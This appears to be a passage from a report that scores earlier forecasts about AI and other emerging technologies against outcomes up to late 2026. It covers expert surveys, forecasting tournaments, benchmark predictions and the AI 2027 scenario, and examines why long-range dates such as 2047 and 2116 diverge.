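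They expected social robots to sense people's emotions and act as "teammates" in structured situations within about five years. That forecast was too early. SoftBank, which made the best-known social robot, Pepper, paused production in 2020 because demand was weak. People did start using AI for company and advice, but they used it on their phones instead of through robots.

In education, the researchers expected AI to help with grading, scheduling and lesson planning so that teachers had more time for their students. Teachers do use it this way. The researchers had considered what AI could do for its intended users, but their outlook for education didn't mention students getting AI to write their essays, the use that alarmed schools most in 2023.

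### What SIENNA's experts predicted

Jansen and colleagues also asked their interviewees which impacts they foresaw in the next 5 to 10 years (by 2023 to 2028) and in the next 20. The shorter-term list has 13 entries. Seven of them predict only an increase in something, such as "increased use of autonomous vehicles", so they were almost certain to come true.

Another two, widespread data mining and widespread use of AI in finance, were already largely true. The review itself described investors' programs making millions of trades a day. "Limited use of AI in voting" is too vague to score.

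The three remaining forecasts were instant spoken translation, AI personal assistants and "substantial battlefield use of autonomous weapons systems". The first two are already widely available, earlier than the experts forecast. Whether the third has come true depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target after a person has chosen it, and observers disagree about whether these drones qualify.

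The 20-year list has the same weakness. One entry is the widespread use of domestic robots. Companies shipped 32.7 million home cleaning robots worldwide in 2025, according to figures in the Economic Daily, so this forecast has probably come true 12 years early if a robot vacuum cleaner counts as a domestic robot. If a domestic robot has to cook and do the laundry, the forecast is still far from coming true.

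The experts also labeled effects inconsistently, and their labels for autonomous weapons can't be scored fairly. They thought these weapons would do more harm than any other application, yet the review listed substantial battlefield use under "positive impacts" for the next 5 to 10 years and widespread use under "negative impacts" for the next 20.

The interviewees were more accurate about energy than much of the literature, which predicted that AI would reduce energy use. They expected it to increase consumption, and data centres have since become an important source of new demand for electricity. Jansen and colleagues had warned that the optimistic view would be "facile" if higher consumption outweighed the savings.

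A later SIENNA analysis in *D4.4* (Jansen, Brey and colleagues, 2019) covered a much longer list of ethical issues, including misuse, mass unemployment and superintelligence. The list was good, but loss of control had its own heading only under robotics. It belongs at least as much under AI now that software agents carry out long tasks.

### The European Commission, NATO and TechEthos

In 2019 the European Commission published *100 Radical Innovation Breakthroughs for the Future*. The researchers used machine learning to search a large body of text for new topics, and people then selected and refined the results. They assessed how mature each topic was and looked about 20 years ahead.

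The study had separate entries for chatbots, speech recognition and computational creativity (programs that produce art, music or writing). It deserves more credit for naming technologies than ETICA, which had a single entry for AI. Three years before ChatGPT, an official could have used the study's list to ask what chatbots might do to schools. But the separate entries had the same drawback as SIENNA's sectors, because one kind of model soon advanced all three technologies.

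NATO's research organisation published *Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040* in 2020. The report named AI as one of eight emerging and disruptive technologies. It expected AI, data and autonomous systems to disrupt military capabilities within 5 to 10 years, if they were not doing so already, but expected quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials to take 10 to 20 years.

The order seems right so far. The date for AI is harder to score because "already, or within ten years" covers any date up to 2030. The forecast would be wrong only if AI had little military effect by then, which looks unlikely given the war in Ukraine.

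TechEthos chose to study climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality. It left out AI because SIENNA and other earlier projects had covered it, so the omission does not count as a failed forecast. Relying on those projects was sensible if their guidance stayed current, but SIENNA finished in 2021, the year before chatbots reached the public. Because AI changes so quickly, the existence of earlier work is a weak reason to leave it out.

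### The Hamburg survey

In *Negative Multiplicity*, a study for a research institute in Hamburg, Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) surveyed 30 experts on 12 military technologies. Four of the 12 were uses of AI: intelligence and command systems, weapons, cyber operations, and information warfare. In autumn 2021, the experts rated each technology's readiness level in the United States, Russia and China for 2021, 2030 and 2040. They also answered dozens of questions about its effects, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5.

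Asking about four uses of AI separately was clearly better than listing AI as a single entry. The experts judged AI for cyber operations and information warfare to be close to deployment or already deployable in 2021. They expected all 12 technologies to be usable on the battlefield in all three countries by 2040.

Favaro and colleagues point out that this last result may be partly due to their questionnaire. People tend to adjust their answers towards a number they are given, and the last year on the questionnaire was 2040. If it had been 2050, the experts might have predicted that some of the technologies would arrive a decade later.

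For almost every technology, the experts agreed more about its future readiness than about its present readiness. The readiness scale stops at 9, so this agreement doesn't show that they were confident in the forecast. If two experts rate a technology 5 and 9 today, and both expect it to mature by 2040, they will both give it a 9 for that year, even though neither has learned anything new.

AI for cyber operations was also already near the top of the scale, which left almost no room to show later progress. The experts agreed completely on its readiness in 2030 and 2040. In 2021 such systems mostly helped people spot intrusions and weak points. That had changed greatly by November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

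The experts mostly forecast harmful effects. They thought that using AI for weapons, cyber operations or information warfare would make arms races and nuclear crises more dangerous and weaken the protection of civilians. They were more hopeful about AI for intelligence and command, which might help leaders understand a crisis better. But they worried that officers would accept a machine's conclusions uncritically and have less time to decide.

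These forecasts are very hard to check because they depend on incentives, which nobody can observe directly. Favaro and colleagues define a stable crisis as one in which nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Information warfare had one small test in March 2022, four months after the survey, when a faked video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. The experts were right that the technology was usable, but the video was crude and fooled few people.

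The sample was small and one-sided. All 30 experts worked in Western Europe or North America, although two of the three countries they rated were Russia and China. They could skip technologies they did not know well, and the survey produced only about 8,000 of the 17,280 possible numerical scores for readiness and effects. An average score therefore reflects roughly 14 people's answers.

Favaro and colleagues also used a program to group the technologies by their expected effects. It put AI for information warfare with anti-satellite weapons, lasers and hypersonic missiles, and the other three uses of AI in a group of their own. This is weak evidence, since there were only 12 technologies in five groups, but it suggests that a use of AI may have more in common with a missile than with another use of AI.

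Their report contains one error that matters for AI. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts are more accurate for information technologies than for technologies with physical effects, but the report cites them as finding the reverse.

### Entries for existing and emerging AI

The table compares the AI entries that are specific enough to discuss. They are not a random sample, and several verdicts depend on judgement.

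| Entry | Project | Stage when listed | Forecast | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in finance | SIENNA | In use | Widespread in 5 to 10 years | Already true when made |
| Spoken translation | SIENNA | In use | Widespread in 5 to 10 years | Right |
| Personal assistants | SIENNA | In use | Widespread in 5 to 10 years | Right |
| AI for cyber operations | Hamburg | In use | Fully deployable by 2030 | Too vague |
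| Domestic robots | SIENNA | In use for cleaning floors | Widespread in 20 years | Too vague |
| Ambient intelligence | ETICA | Emerging | Socially relevant in 10 to 15 years | Too early for the full vision |
| Social robots as teammates | SIENNA | Emerging | About 5 years | Too early |
| AI as an author | SIENNA | Emerging | Some time before 2038 | Right, but far sooner than the horizon suggested |
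| Fully automated radiology | SIENNA | Emerging | Not before 2038 | Still open |

The entries for AI already in use have the better record. None was clearly wrong, but most were easy to get right because the forecaster only had to expect current trends to continue. The entries that fail are usually too vague to score.

The entries for emerging AI were riskier and contain all the clear timing errors. Forecasters expected devices and robots too early, and machines that write and draw much too late. The sample is tiny, but a plausible reason is that robots and smart homes need factories, common standards and hardware that works in untidy rooms, while a better language model needs none of these to reach people who already own a phone.

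A correct forecast about an existing technology can also mislead. In 2018 personal assistants were programs such as Siri and Alexa, which set timers and answered simple questions. The experts who expected such assistants to become widespread were right about the name and the date. But the assistants that people now use to write essays, plan holidays and talk through their problems are based on a different technique, and their effects have little to do with setting timers. An assessor who had planned for wider use of the 2018 products would not have been prepared for those effects.

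## Forecasts made for AI alone

Some forecasters study only AI. They survey researchers, hold scored forecasting tournaments, or write detailed scenarios, and they usually give numbers and dates. Several of those dates have passed, so readers can check their forecasts more strictly than an entry such as "increased use of autonomous vehicles".

### How AI forecasters make the three choices

Forecasters ask people either for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of happening, such as 50%, or for the probability that it will happen by a given year. Someone with consistent beliefs would describe the same curve of probability over time either way, but people's answers tend to imply later dates when the forecaster names the year.

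The definition of a milestone sets the level of readiness being forecast. A capability is feasible if somebody could build it, demonstrated once somebody has, and deployed when people use it. A demonstration corresponds roughly to TRL 6 or 7 and deployment to TRL 9. Feasibility has no corresponding TRL, because a capability can be feasible before anyone has built anything.

Most AI forecasters track capability and leave out legal, ethical and social effects, probably because capability is easier to measure. A program can score a benchmark overnight, but there is no agreed way to measure whether courts have become fairer.

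### The largest survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They reached about 18,500 researchers, offered each $50, and received 2,778 responses (15%). The journal version appeared in October 2025.

For each milestone, half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Their headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

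They asked about two very general milestones. The first is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labor", is reached when machines can do the same for every occupation.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
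| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The predicted date for AI to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022. A separate survey from late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave 2060 for a similar milestone. The predicted date for every task then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Answers about 32 narrower tasks moved by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Long-range answers were therefore much less stable than short-range ones, and six years of agreement on about 2060 did not show that the date was accurate.

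Grace and colleagues did ask about social effects. For instance, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. But people may be concerned about something because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible, and nobody can check a level of concern against what later happens.

An earlier survey has a similar problem even though its answers are numbers. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly do then and in five years. The median answers were 21.5% and 40%. The five years ended in 2023, but scoring the forecast would require a list of all paid tasks and a test for each.

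### The 69-year gap

The forecast dates for every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, which is strange because the milestones are nearly the same. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, already showed the gap, with full automation of labour forecast to be 122 years away.

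Taken literally, the survey's definitions rule out deployment as an explanation for any of the 69-year gap, because both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe the estimate for full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Respondents may not have read the question literally, and Grace and colleagues accept that some may have had adoption in mind when they thought about occupations. Even then, adoption might not explain the whole 69-year delay. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, factories took a few decades to make good use of electric motors, so 69 years would be long unless respondents expected the last occupations to take much longer than factories did.

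Grace and colleagues also presented the questions differently. They told only the people asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date, people asked about occupations considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They may have chosen a later date because they had just thought of a job that is hard to automate. Respondents may also have imagined physical work more readily for occupations than for tasks.

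The choice between fixing years and fixing probabilities also had a large effect. For every task, it changed the 50% date from 2040 (17 years ahead) to 2057 (34 years ahead). But Grace and colleagues used both versions equally for both milestones, so this effect probably contributes little to the gap between the milestones.

Measuring the gap in years also makes it look larger. The average curve for occupations rises from 10% to 50% over 79 years, or about half a percentage point a year, while the curve for tasks rises by two points a year. A ten-point change in respondents' confidence would therefore move the date for occupations by about 20 years and the date for tasks by about five. At the 10% level, the two milestones are only ten years apart. The forecasts still differ, since respondents gave the task milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2047 and the occupation milestone perhaps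 15%.

The survey can't show how much of the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 comes from deployment and how much from framing. A simple experiment would help, in which researchers ask one random group when machines *could* do every occupation and another when they *will* be doing so, with everything else identical. The 2047 date was never meant to predict when jobs will disappear, and 2116 is a poor guide to that until someone runs this experiment.

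### Newer expert panels

Respondents gave these answers three years ago, before anyone had seen a model that could work on a task for hours. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, is a newer source that regularly surveys more than 300 experts. It also includes superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the forecasting round from April and May 2026. The milestone was a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance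 before 2100 and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 50% chance by 2050 applies only if the event happens at all. The chance of that is 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, which implies that the overall probability would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

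LEAP's forecasts do not show that experts have become more sceptical since 2023, because its panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. Its milestone also requires a product on sale and a majority that recognises it. Both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's overall importance in 2040 when the panel answered that question twice over nine months.

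Near-term AI capability still surprised the experts and superforecasters. Their median forecasts for the longest METR task horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, respectively. On May 8, before the forecasting round had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

LEAP has also begun to cover more dimensions. The round in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* included questions about democratic backsliding and losses from cybercrime. It should eventually be possible to check these forecasts against outcomes, unlike answers about levels of concern.

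### When does a mathematical problem count as solved?

The difference between feasible, demonstrated and recognised became important in autumn 2026. Of the 39 tasks in Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics without further human input. The survey's examples included the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The 50% date was 2050, 27 years after the survey.

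In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof's 17 million lines of computer-checkable code the next day.

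| Forecast | What has to happen | Forecast date or probability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | A leading laboratory could get AI to solve such a problem without further human input | 50% by 2050 | Probably met |
| LEAP | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps, and the Clay Institute accepts the solution | About 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solved, but not yet accepted |
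| Metaculus | An AI working independently solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result | Median of December 2035 | Not yet met |

The Metaculus entry, from *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), is the median forecast of just 17 people on a public forecasting site. The first row includes "probably" because a human contributed to the work. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics.

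In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland gave the 2027 version of LEAP's question only 2% because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. Under LEAP's wording, the answer will be "no" even though AI solved the problem in 2026. An assessor who used the 2% or the eventual "no" as evidence about capability would be badly misled.

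A panel of mathematicians must also agree that AI's part in the solution probably could not have been produced without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician's 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, became public. If that draft is correct, the panel might hesitate to accept the Riemann solution, though it could still accept the Navier–Stokes one.

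Mayland gave a 40% probability for 2030, about twice the panel's median. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. That date was close to right for the field, but this is a single remark, and company leaders make many predictions that people forget when they fail.

The proofs are also weak evidence about other long-range forecasts. Grace and colleagues' survey forecast a 50% chance that AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, and progress in mathematics is little evidence of progress in robotics. Understanding AI similarly questions whether the ability shown in the proofs extends far beyond mathematics and programming.

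### Benchmark forecasts that have come due

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have been resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, models reached scores that superforecasters had given a 7% to 20% chance and experts a 21% to 44% chance.

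The forecasters were least accurate about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

A common way to score such answers is the Brier score, (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters' answer scores about 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, while an answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, though they are related because similar models produced all of them.

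Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

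*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 AI forecasts with horizons from six months to more than six years. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. About 70% of the final forecasts scored better than a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible range. The average score of the final forecasts was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, so the AI questions seem to have been unusually hard.

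Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through the AI Digest newsletter and social media, with results at the end of 2025. The last column shows the actual improvement divided by the expected improvement, both measured from the best score at the end of 2024.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
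|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

Two of the five median forecasts were almost exact. The forecast for SWE-bench was too high, and those for Cybench and OSWorld were too low. This is a good record for a year of rapid change. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and they were no more accurate than the rest.

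Forecasters could extrapolate from existing scores on all five benchmarks. They had less evidence for judging whether a model would cross a threshold for the first time. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. A similar question about persuasion has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April. This can happen with any milestone that a company defines for itself.

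The annual State of AI Report has a longer record of one-year forecasts. Its team made 69 from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasts have no probabilities attached, so it is hard to tell whether the 48% hit rate is an excellent result for bold predictions or a poor one for safe predictions.

### Revenue, adoption and public opinion

The largest error in the 2025 survey was in the revenue forecast. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would have raised the forecast to only about $19 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

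The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Other forecasters have been too optimistic about revenue. A 2026 scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* compares his rough projection of $100 billion a year with the most generous estimate in March 2026, which was $60 billion. He may turn out to have been only months early, since Fortune reported in November that Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter.

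Revenue measures what customers spend, so it can grow quickly while most organisations hardly change. Robotaxis give a more direct test of adoption. In late 2024 driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. LEAP's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, while Mayland forecast 2.2% by assuming that the share would double each year. He thought the experts had paid too little attention to regulation, manufacturing and the need to expand city by city. It will be useful to compare the outcome with that of the mathematics question, on which he was more optimistic than the panel.

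The 2026 edition of the yearly survey opened in January, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its final scores will not be available until 2027 because the year is not over.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates programming and then AI research. This detail makes the scenario easy to check against events.

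AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, 12 months of predicted progress takes about 18 months. SWE-bench scores were far below the prediction. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

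The 65% depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graph the group originally published for METR's task horizon contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace on the group's corrected curve.

By summer 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may be due to the group having dropped the older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores.

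The scenario's qualitative predictions have a mixed record. It was right that coding agents would become important before other kinds. It predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was at most two months. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently has not happened. The group's largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, which the 2025 survey's respondents overestimated.

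The group made all of these assessments of its own work, although it published the calculations. *AI 2027 Tracker* is by someone with no connection to the group, but it partly relies on the group's grades for calibration, so agreement between the two is not fully independent evidence.

The group moved its forecasts later during 2025. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. Since the summer, the forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. This makes them clearer but harder to score, because if a milestone comes late after a government or company has slowed development, the group can reasonably say that its condition was not met.

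### Whether AI is harder to forecast than other technologies

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) argued in *Forecasting AI Progress* that AI is especially difficult to forecast, for several reasons. Progress is hard to measure, and AI's applications are varied and keep changing. Intelligence is hard to define, and the tests psychologists use for people do not carry over to machines. AI also consists of many subfields, any of which could transform the economy on its own, so a forecaster has to follow them all.

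The measurement problem has eased. Nothing like METR's task horizon existed in 2020, and the 2025 survey suggests that people can forecast benchmark scores a year ahead fairly well. But benchmarks still quickly stop being useful.

General-purpose models have made the variety of applications a stronger reason now than it was in 2020. Defining intelligence has become easier to avoid. LEAP's milestone refers to occupations, tasks and costs, so it doesn't require a definition of intelligence, although checking every occupation would be an enormous job.

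The point about subfields has largely reversed, because language models have advanced many of them together. Forecasters now have fewer separate trends to follow, but one misjudgement about language models undermines all their forecasts. AI also now speeds up its own development, which is another reason to distrust old trends, and one that Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not list.

They also described a successful forecast. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a computer would overtake the world champion in 1997. Chess had a single agreed rating and decades of data, while "machine intelligence" in general, the subject of many of the failed forecasts, had neither. Vague targets may therefore explain the failures as much as anything peculiar to AI does. The tournament's forecasts of carbon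 capture were also badly wrong, so large errors are not unique to AI.

### What an unfinished record can show

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The few long-range forecasts with outcomes are also a biased sample. Suppose someone dates 100 milestones to 2050, and half will come earlier and half later. By 2026 a few may have arrived, and each will make the forecaster look too cautious. Nobody can show that any of the other dates were too early until after 2050. The 2023 survey's forecasts for mathematical proofs were wrong, but these errors don't show that its respondents were too cautious in general.

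Short-term forecasts avoid this bias if someone scores all of them, including those for milestones that were not reached. Grace and colleagues' list of 39 tasks could be scored this way. If respondents gave each of 20 tasks a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, about ten should be feasible by then. But a single better model could make 15 of them feasible at once, so the 20 tasks provide much less evidence than 20 independent events would.

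Good short-range forecasters may be no better than others at long-range questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A government therefore can't use those accuracy scores to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust.

Inconsistent answers can reveal a problem before any outcome is known. Examples are the 69-year gap and the 17-year difference between the two ways of asking about every task. Neither shows which date is wrong, but an official who sees "2047" should know that different wording could have moved it by several years.

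The tournament's next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will be easy to look up, but it will depend on his definition as well as on what AI can do.
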